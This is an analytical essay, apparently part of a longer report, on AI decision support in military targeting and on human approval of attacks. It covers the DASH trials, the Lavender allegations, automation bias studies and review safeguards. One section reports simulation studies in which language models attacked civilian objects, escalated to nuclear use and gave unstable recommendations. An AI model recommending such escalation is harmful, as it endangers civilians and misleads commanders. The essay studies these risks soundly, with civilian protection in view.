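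Correcting the US method for estimating casualties could make commanders more or less cautious. According to an analysis quoted by Defense Daily, if the method overestimates casualties in some situations, fixing it would give commanders more freedom to attack. If it underestimates them, fixing it would remove an error that leads to deaths.

### Two attacks with the same average

An estimate can be accurate and still mislead if the screen shows only an average. Suppose a local commander may approve attacks with up to five expected civilian deaths and must refer anything above that to a more senior officer. Two proposals arrive:

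| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | 3 deaths for certain | 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 30 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |
| Most likely result | 3 | 0 |
| Worst result | 3 | 30 |
| Chance of more than 5 deaths | None | 1 in 10 |

The average for attack B is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3, so both attacks pass. But attack B has a one in ten chance of killing 30 people, which is six times the cut-off. If the commander approves ten attacks like B, the chance that at least one of them kills 30 people is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

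No single figure describes both attacks properly. The average makes them look equal, the most likely result makes B look better, and the worst result makes A look better. The average is useful for forecasting the toll of a campaign, since 100 attacks of either kind would kill about 300 people, but it is much less useful to someone who has to approve one attack.

The display for attack B should show something like this: "This attack will probably kill no civilians. There is a one in ten chance that it will kill about 30, which would exceed the limit of 5, because families may be sheltering in the basement. The average across outcomes is 3 deaths. Nobody has observed the entrance since yesterday."

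What the commander should do next depends on the reason for the 10%. If staff do not know whether the basement is occupied, a few more hours of observation might settle the question, and the duty to take feasible precautions favours waiting. If the risk is that the bomb might miss, more observation will not help, but a different weapon or time of day might. Attack A involves neither kind of doubt, so the commander has to decide directly whether the target is worth three lives.

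The 10% is an estimate. If the true chance is 20%, the average rises to six and attack B fails the test, so the display should give a range when staff are unsure of the probability.

A better cut-off would take account of the risk as well as the average. For example, the order could require referral of any attack with more than a 5% chance of killing more than five civilians. Attack B would then go to the senior officer. Choosing 5% is another value judgment, but a commander would have made it openly and in advance.

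### Whether proportionality can be reduced to a number

Several armed forces have used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a threshold for the number of civilian casualties forecast from a strike. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that it encourages commanders to treat a legal judgment as arithmetic. If the forecast falls below the threshold, a force may approve the strike without higher approval or further legal checks. Dorsey cites an Israeli operator who told +972 Magazine that forces could bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform without special permission, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians.

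Dorsey argues that the legal rule of proportionality requires a commander to assess each attack in its context, whereas a cut-off applies one figure to many attacks. The commander must also consider things that are hard to model, such as ambiguous intelligence, an enemy's intentions and moral reasons for restraint. Dorsey adds that the assessment is meant to be difficult because the stakes are so high. A tool that makes it feel easy may remove some of the thought the law requires.

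Dorsey warns of anchoring, the psychological tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. If staff tell a commander to expect two deaths and later learn that families have moved into the warehouse, the commander may adjust the figure too little. Over time, commanders who always start from a machine's estimate may also lose the skill of making their own. These problems predate AI, but AI can spread them across many more attacks. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) traces this use of numbers in targeting to the Vietnam War, and argues that forces must exhaust every precaution before and during the proportionality assessment.

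The reply is that commanders already need estimates to judge well. A commander who does not know whether an attack will kill two people or 200 cannot judge whether the harm would be excessive. French joint doctrine, published by the armed forces' centre for concepts and doctrine (CICDE, 2014), describes the estimate as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". Dorsey also accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

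Some people who work to reduce civilian harm defend the cut-off, which was removed from US doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that such figures are "critical for ensuring that there is some conversation around civilian casualties". She said that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss before a campaign how much harm is acceptable.

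These positions are closer than they first appear, since none of them holds that a number can settle proportionality. They differ mostly over what happens to attacks below the cut-off. If the figure only determines who must decide, the local commander still has to weigh each attack, and could refuse one that would kill a single civilian to destroy an empty truck. But if staff treat the figure as permission, nobody weighs the attack. The Israeli operator describes this second practice, and Dorsey's criticism of it is convincing.

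A force can reduce the risk of anchoring and still use the forecast. Before seeing it, the commander could write down what the attack is expected to achieve and what level of civilian harm would rule it out. The software would then show the forecast beside that note. This would take a minute or two for a planned attack, but may be impractical when a target is about to disappear.

### Simulated courses of action

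A course of action is a possible plan, which might set out the aircraft's route, the choice of weapons and the order of attack. A simulation takes the plan, the forces on each side and some assumptions about the enemy, then calculates what might happen. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design for a system that would compare plans by their chance of success, estimated damage and reliability. The system would also show the commander how it derived each result and in which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage.

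Tools that let commanders simulate plans during live operations are at an early stage. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) reports that current command systems have no such simulation built in. Corbett, of the US Army Cyber Institute, is developing a prototype to fill this gap, but the full system is unfinished.

The most important hidden setting is often the assumption about how the enemy will respond. Suppose plan 1 scores 80 if the enemy does what staff expect and 20 if it does something else, while plan 2 scores 60 and 50. A program that considers only the expected response will recommend plan 1, and one that compares worst cases will recommend plan 2. Cautious and bold commanders could reasonably choose differently, so the program should show both results. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) tests this weakness by letting the opposing side try several responses and keep the most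 damaging one. Its scores come from an invented benchmark, so they do not indicate how a plan would perform in a war.

The score combines things that people value differently. A designer has to decide how much a lost aircraft counts relative to a six-hour delay, and whether civilian deaths lower the score or appear separately. If civilian deaths are only part of the total, a faster plan can outrank one that is safer for civilians without anyone noticing why.

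### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The most detailed public evidence on machine-made plans comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week trials in Las Vegas, software developers watch military crews work, then build tools for one part of the job. The first took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The next two produced these published comparisons:

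| Trial | Task | Software | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 8 seconds, 10 options | About 16 minutes, 3 options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce a plan with several steps | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable |

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's account of DASH 2, reports that the software was about as accurate as the human crews. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. For one tool, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and developers thought one adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

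Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, was more cautious. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that some of the software's options were not completely viable, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A planner could quickly catch that mistake in a list of ten options, but with 300 options per problem, even a 3% error rate would leave nine bad ones to find.

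DASH 3 tested six companies' tools and one built by an Air Force team, alongside operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, written by Henley, reports that organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a useful starting point.

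Comparing 97% with 48% overstates the software's general advantage, because the first figure is for the best tool and the second is for the human crews overall. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and one hour to work under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the guidance so that its software could use them.

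The result still has some value despite these conditions, because real crews also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. The trial shows that software with well-prepared data can produce workable plans very quickly. But planning is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The published results measure whether plans were viable and tactically valid, but not whether they would have harmed civilians. Organisers also added the weather by hand, which matters given the mistake in DASH 2.

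DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes how the Air Force joined several tools in May 2026 to identify objects, match weapons or other capabilities to them and then generate plans. One captain said the crew completed five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund reported faster decisions but said the analysis was still under way. Chaining tools can also compound errors. If each of three steps is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chain is right about 86% of the time.

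*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a later trial in which organisers changed the rules of engagement while crews were working. This is a valuable test because a rule change can make a plan unauthorised. The account gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how well the tools handled the change.

### Language models in crisis simulations

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models control of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all the models escalated early on, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than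 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested models' targeting decisions in 90 simulated conflicts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose to attack civilian objects. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also assigned a civilian casualty value to each action available to the models. The average value of the actions they chose rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 near the end, so a short test might have missed the worst behaviour.

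Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 nuclear crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Full nuclear war occurred three times, but two of those came from a rule that randomly turned some actions into more extreme ones.

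GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

The rules probably explain some of the models' aggression. The player who chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a player with a large enough lead won the game, so escalating was often a good strategy. Real leaders also have to consider casualties, their allies and what happens after the crisis.

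Jensen and colleagues got a very different result by asking single questions. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, although the models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%.

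Part of the gap between 95% and 2% comes from what each study counted. Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two choices each. If players used nuclear weapons in 2% of choices, and each choice were independent, about 47% of games would still include nuclear use. Other differences between the studies, including the territorial reward for escalation, probably account for much of the rest.

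The more useful finding for decision support is that the models' answers changed easily. Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation prompt five times, and all five runs agreed on only 43% of the prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though the gap may partly reflect real differences in policy. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by up to eight percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

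### What simulated escalation means for real commanders

These studies do not show that a model advising a colonel would recommend an unlawful or reckless attack. In most of them, the model played a leader in an invented crisis, without a staff, a lawyer or rules of engagement. The researchers tested general-purpose models, most of which have newer replacements, rather than military systems with their own instructions and data. They also did not measure whether the advice changed a human commander's decision.

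The studies also cannot show that the models are worse than people in general. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree on the same questions. A low rate of nuclear use does not prove that a model is safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

The simulations give good reason to distrust a model's single answer. If adding a deadline or asking again can change the recommendation, a commander who sees one confident plan does not know how easily the model might have recommended another. This applies to ordinary attacks as well as nuclear crises, because commanders often work to deadlines and staff describe the same situation in different words.

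A unit can test its own system before using it. For the rocket launcher, staff could ask the model for a recommendation 20 times, with and without a deadline, and vary the order of the options. The options should include "wait for another drone pass" and "do not attack", since a model that can choose only between weapons will always recommend an attack. If the model recommends the bomb 12 times and waiting eight times, the colonel should see both counts and the reasons given for each.

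## The human decision to approve or refuse

Suppose a colonel has to decide whether to attack a rocket launcher, and staff have provided the target file, a forecast of harm and the software's advice. If the colonel approves the attack, the signature looks the same whether the decision took ten seconds or ten minutes, so a record of human approval does not prove that anyone weighed the attack.

### What makes an approval a judgment

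An approval is a judgment if the approver could realistically have refused and had a fair chance of noticing a good reason to. This depends on several conditions:

- Time: the colonel can read the file, ask a question and hear the answer.
- Information: some of the evidence comes from outside the system that made the recommendation, such as the original drone film.
- Training: the colonel knows what kinds of mistake the software makes and roughly how often.
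- Freedom to refuse: superiors accept a refusal, or a request for another drone pass, without punishing it. If time runs out, the attack lapses.
- Refusals in practice: over hundreds of files, the colonel turns some down.

A colonel who has a free hour but only the software's summary can check little more than whether the summary contradicts itself. Giving the colonel more data may not help, because a model may draw on thousands of items, far more than a reviewer can read. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety audits quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, says that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation".

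An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) questions whether human judgment has to come at the final confirmation. It describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what a system has already detected and classified. That confirmation may "become a ritual". The commander may have exercised judgment earlier, by setting the area, the kinds of target, the confidence thresholds and the conditions for aborting.

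The argument for authorising attacks in advance is good for intercepting missiles over open sea, where almost anything that fits the target description is a threat, but weaker for attacks on buildings. A commander can decide in advance to attack naval barracks but cannot know then that a particular barracks has become a school, so someone still has to look at that building before it is attacked.

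### Two ways to misjudge a machine's advice

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, causes two kinds of mistake. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a user acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission when a user fails to act because the system raised no alarm. If US staff felt reassured about the school in Minab because Maven raised no alarm, they made an error of omission.

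The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. It occurs when people reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

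In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias, which is relying too heavily on automated advice, and algorithm aversion, which is distrusting it too much. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Overall, people were more likely to change their answers when they believed the adviser was well tested. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The survey covered ordinary adults, so it did not show whether military training makes a difference.

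### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave a first answer, then usually received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a person, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

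| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
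| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be, which the public hardly did. This is encouraging for training, but only if the description of the testing is accurate. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

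The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which implies roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so their count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. That could explain much of the apparent excess of algorithm aversion over automation bias. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

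The two groups differed in more than training. With two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing may be sensible to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex. But the adjustment cannot show which part of a cadet's education caused the gap, and the surveys were three years apart.

The cadets' task was very different from approving attacks. They did ten rounds in about 12 minutes, with no fatigue, no superior demanding results and no lives at stake. The experiment could not detect errors of omission. The advice was wrong often enough to keep people alert, whereas a good targeting system might be right 95 times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy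 varied. Officers who use a reliable system every day may therefore do worse than the cadets.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known allegations of formal approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two systems, the Gospel and Lavender, citing unnamed intelligence and air force sources. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* dates the Gospel investigation to November 2023 and the Lavender investigation to four months later.

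The Gospel identified dozens of buildings and other structures a day as possible targets, according to a summary by Common Dreams, while Lavender marked people. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Washington Post, reported that Lavender scored each person on the likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could changing phones or addresses often. Many people change address during a war for innocent reasons, so address changes may become a less reliable sign at the time an army most wants to use them.

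An extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) alleges that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said people often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Ynetnews reported that the army approved wide use of Lavender after a random sample suggested it was right 90% of the time. An intelligence officer described constant pressure to supply more targets.

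If 10% of the names were wrong, a list of 1,000 would include about 100 people who were not militants. Checking that each target was male would catch very few of these errors, because most of the 100 would presumably be men.

Later reports added to these allegations. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) described a 20-second review for "time constrained targets" and systems that ran at confidence levels as low as 80%. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* repeated an intelligence source's remark to Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

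The Israeli army (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it did not produce a list of people whom forces could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to assess the expected harm of each strike. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. According to an extract on Slashdot, an analyst vets the recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank. In the Post's report, carried by the NZ Herald, the army said that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

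Researchers disagree about how much of the criticism is valid. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the errors reflected the confidence levels commanders chose to accept. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, because in both, software gathers the data and a person approves the result, but they differ on whether anyone analysed the result before approval. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army.

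The army's reply mostly describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did. Both accounts can be accurate if officers ignored the rules or if commanders relaxed them. The 20 seconds may also have followed a longer review by another analyst, which would make them less alarming. Records of who opened each file, what they looked at and how often they refused would help settle the matter.

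The source who gave the 20-second figure also spoke of handling dozens of targets a day, according to Common Dreams. At 20 seconds each, sixty targets take 20 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the shift, the haste is better explained by the reported lack of any duty to look further than by the number of targets alone.

### The arithmetic of workload

In other cases, the number of targets alone can make careful review impossible. US forces selected more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, reportedly ten times as many as before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reported that they had struck more than 13,000 by mid-April.

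Suppose a headquarters has to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one at a time. Only the total and the period come from Iran, and all the other figures below are invented. Each approver works one 12-hour shift, or 720 minutes, without a break:

*minutes per target = approvers × 720 ÷ targets*

If 20 approvers each work 12 hours and divide 1,000 targets among them, they have 14.4 minutes for each target. Five approvers would have 3.6 minutes, in which to review the file, the imagery and the lawyer's advice and decide whether the harm would be excessive.

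Now suppose that 5% of the files are wrong and that review catches 60% of those:

*errors that pass = 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 20*

Reviewers would refuse 30 of the 50 wrong files and approve the other 20, and the headquarters would attack those 20 wrong targets. If the shorter reviews cut the catch rate from 60% to 30%, reviewers would approve 35 wrong files. Better files help as much as better reviewers. At the original catch rate, halving the share of wrong files to 2.5% would cut the number approved from 20 to 10 without giving reviewers more time.

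Approvers have more time for new targets when staff prepared the others before the war. Suppose approvers had already studied 800 of the 1,000 targets, and each of those now needs only a two-minute check for changes. The checks take 1,600 of the 3,600 minutes that five approvers have, leaving ten minutes for each of the 200 new targets. A large number of strikes on the first day therefore does not prove that nobody examined the targets. But two minutes is enough only if approvers have a recent image, and Minab was a fixed site that staff had reviewed several times.

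US doctrine also allows a commander to approve a whole list of targets with one signature. Most of the checking then has to happen when staff validate each target, and the same arithmetic applies to the staff.

### What refusals can show

In the invented example, an approver who catches 60% of the wrong files should refuse about 3% of all files. The chance of such an approver refusing none of 50 files is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so an officer who does this is not suspicious. With 200 files the chance falls to about 0.2%. If an officer refuses none of those, either the files are much better than the headquarters assumed or the officer is not catching the bad ones.

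The refusal rate cannot show which explanation is right. A headquarters should have someone other than the approving officer re-examine a sample of the approved files. It should also count requests for more information, because an officer who asks for another drone pass has exercised judgment even if the attack later goes ahead. A refusal quota would only encourage officers to refuse good files.

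### The congressional hearing of September 2026

Human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

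Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies and states to stop providing AI for any step of an attack.

The witnesses' warning is consistent with the workload arithmetic, but it is expert opinion and does not measure how often approval fails. It also does not show that a moratorium is the right response. A moratorium would remove software that identifies clinics as well as software that produces too many targets. If the problem is that approvers lack time and independent evidence, a government could require that they have both and keep the tools.

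*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) followed in November with questions for lawmakers to ask Pentagon officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The most useful answers would give the number of targets per approver, the median review time, and the number of refusals.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is for the approver to form a provisional view before seeing the recommendation. The colonel would look at the drone film, write "launcher, probably loaded, people nearby" and only then see the software's ranking. If the ranking conflicted with the note, the colonel would have a reason to look again.

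The West Point participants worked in this order and rarely followed wrong advice, but the experiment cannot show whether the order helped, because all of them answered first. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question a system's output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

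The method works best when the approver can judge the raw evidence. It adds little if a colonel sees only a name and a score, because the colonel then has no evidence on which to form a view.

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, introduced in the House on 17 July 2026, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would rule out using a second model to confirm the first. However, the outdated database entry for the school in Minab was also a non-AI source. The rule would protect civilians better if it required a recent observation that the software had not used.

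### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors the first missed, but needs time and a separate view of the evidence. The table extends the invented example, with 20 approvers and 50 wrong files among 1,000. The table's figures hold only if each reviewer still catches 60% of errors despite having less time. In the last row, 30 of the 50 wrong files are among the 200 riskiest.

| Arrangement | Minutes per review | Errors that pass |
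|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14.4 | 20 |
| Two independent reviewers for every file | 7.2 | 8 |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 7.2 | 20 |
| A second, independent reviewer for the 200 riskiest files | 12 | About 13 |

Reviewing only the riskiest files twice gives more than half the benefit of reviewing every file twice, for a fifth of the extra work. This approach depends on the headquarters knowing which files are risky, and a wrong label can hide the risk. Files on any building that civilians might use should therefore be reviewed twice, even if they describe the building as military.

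It is easier to require a second signature than to ensure that the second officer judges independently. If that officer sees that a colonel has already approved the target, disagreeing takes some courage. The headquarters could hide the first decision until the second officer has decided.

### Slowing the tempo

A cap on tempo limits how many attacks a headquarters may approve with the people it has. If an approver must spend at least 15 minutes on each file, 20 approvers can handle at most 960 files a day and five can handle 240. Commanders who wanted more attacks would have to supply more approvers. This addresses the pressure the Israeli intelligence officer described, because a demand for more targets could no longer reduce the time spent on each one.

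A cap creates a military disadvantage. A launcher may fire again while its file is awaiting review, and an enemy who knows the limit could try to exceed it by presenting many targets at once. Some fleeting targets and defence against incoming fire would need exemptions. The disadvantage is smallest for fixed sites, which staff can review before a planned war begins.

Time alone does not guarantee attention, because an officer can leave a file open for 15 minutes while doing something else. The cap would make careful review possible, but the headquarters would still have to check that it happens.

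### Planting false files

A headquarters can measure its reviewers' performance by planting target files it knows are wrong. A planted file might describe a clinic as a barracks or use an old photograph with a new date. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine.

Testing reviewers on more files gives a more precise estimate of how many they catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A unit would therefore need to collect results over many exercises before relying on them or comparing individual officers.

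Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate systems gives some reason to expect this, although it is not a test of planted files. Someone might attack a planted target, so units should use the method in exercises first. In live operations, the system that sends orders would have to block any attack on a planted target, even if an officer had approved it.

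### The Australian draft procedures

The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published five draft procedures in 2026 for units to adapt. The article opens with a scene at 02:47. A system supplied by an ally recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, the commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to advise. The drafts are:

- a spoken exchange in which the operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each
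- a flag for recommendations based on doubtful data, or from a partner's model or one that has recently changed
- a second authority for attacks above a set level of risk
- five questions for the legal officer to ask
- a review after each AI-derived strike, which feeds into later doctrine.

The article offers these questions as examples and gives no test results. The most valuable is the legal officer's first question, whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". A commander who cannot answer it has a reason to refuse. But five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds each, so the answers have to be ready before the 30 seconds begin.

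The spoken exchange is less convincing. It would reveal a missing source, but hearing "point nine four" aloud could also make the commander more confident without adding evidence. The flag is also limited, because it changes the paperwork and the later review but does not stop the strike. A unit could make it more useful by requiring a second authority's approval whenever a flagged target is near civilians.

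The Cove ends by reminding commanders that they can say no. The drafts would support this better if they stated what happens after a refusal. In the rocket launcher case, a refusal could automatically keep the drone overhead, return the file to the analysts with the colonel's reason, and prevent the staff from taking the same file to another officer without that reason attached.

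## Whether an AI system may issue or validate the authorisation

A colonel who takes advice from software still decides whether to approve the attack. Software could also take over part of the authorisation itself. Whether it should depends on which part, because confirming a colonel's signature is very different from ordering an attack, even though both can be called "authorisation".

### Four cases

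In the case of the rocket launcher beside the warehouse, software might do any of the following:

- Form check: it confirms that the approval came from the colonel, that the colonel may approve attacks of this kind, and that the approval has not expired.
- Substance check: it assesses whether the attack complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and reports the result to the colonel.
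- Veto: it can stop an attack that the colonel has approved.
- Machine approval: its own approval is enough for the attack to go ahead.

Anyone can confirm whether an authorisation is valid in form by checking the signature, the signer's delegated authority and the time limit. An ordinary program can make these checks the same way every time, so they do not require a language model. If the program wrongly rejects an approval, the officer who issued it can usually issue another within a minute. The main risk is that a crew may take "approval valid" to mean that the target is correct.

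Parts of a substance check, such as looking for a ban on cluster munitions, are just as mechanical, but judging whether two deaths in the warehouse would be excessive is not. Assaad and Dorsey (*Designing Lawful Military AI*, 2025) write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible. The objection is mainly that a busy colonel, though able to disagree with the software, will not do so because of automation bias.

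An AI system that can veto an attack takes part of the decision away from the commander. The law of war requires commanders to cancel unlawful attacks but does not oblige them to carry out lawful ones, so a system that can only stop attacks is easier to defend than one that can start them. But if the system blocks an attack on a rocket launcher and the launcher fires again, people may die because of a decision that no commander made.

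If a machine approves an attack, an error can kill people without anyone having considered whether the attack should happen. The other three arrangements still require a person to approve it.

A system can shift from one case to another after a military has fielded it. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Maven began as a tool for analysing video before its operators repurposed it for targeting. A form check could change similarly. Suppose it rejects any order whose coordinates differ from those the colonel approved, and a programmer later adds a tolerance so that trivial differences do not cause delays. With a tolerance of five metres the software is still checking form, but with a tolerance of two kilometres it would be approving attacks on places the colonel never considered.

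### Law and responsibility

The legal argument for a human decision starts from the wording of Article 57, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Assaad and Dorsey hold that these duties fall on states and commanders, who cannot outsource them to technology. If software approves an attack by itself, the duties may have gone unperformed.

The best reply to the legal argument is that people can carry out their Article 57 duties in advance. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences has decided that they should destroy incoming missiles, and Article 57 does not require a fresh decision for each one. This is correct, so the legal argument does not rule out every automatic attack, but it does rule out any attack whose lawfulness nobody has assessed. A commander who decides early must already know enough to judge the likely harm, and someone must be able to stop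 the attack if the facts change.

A separate argument is that when an opaque system involving many people causes harm, it may be difficult to identify anyone to hold accountable. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) explains this problem, which legal scholars call a responsibility gap. The engineers did not choose the target, and the commander may have had no way to foresee the mistake.

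States could close part of this gap by naming an officer who answers for everything the software approves. Assaad and Dorsey themselves say that command responsibility persists however autonomous the system is. But that officer would answer for choosing to use the system, and a prosecutor would struggle to connect that choice with one bad attack among thousands. Human approval does not guarantee accountability either. People handled the Minab target for years, and the Pentagon has still not published its findings on who was at fault. But a named human approver at least gives investigators someone to question about the particular attack.

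### Dignity and human error

Some opponents of machine approval would object even if the machine never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a legal scholar and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. On this view, a decision to kill is so grave that a human being should first consider the reasons against it.

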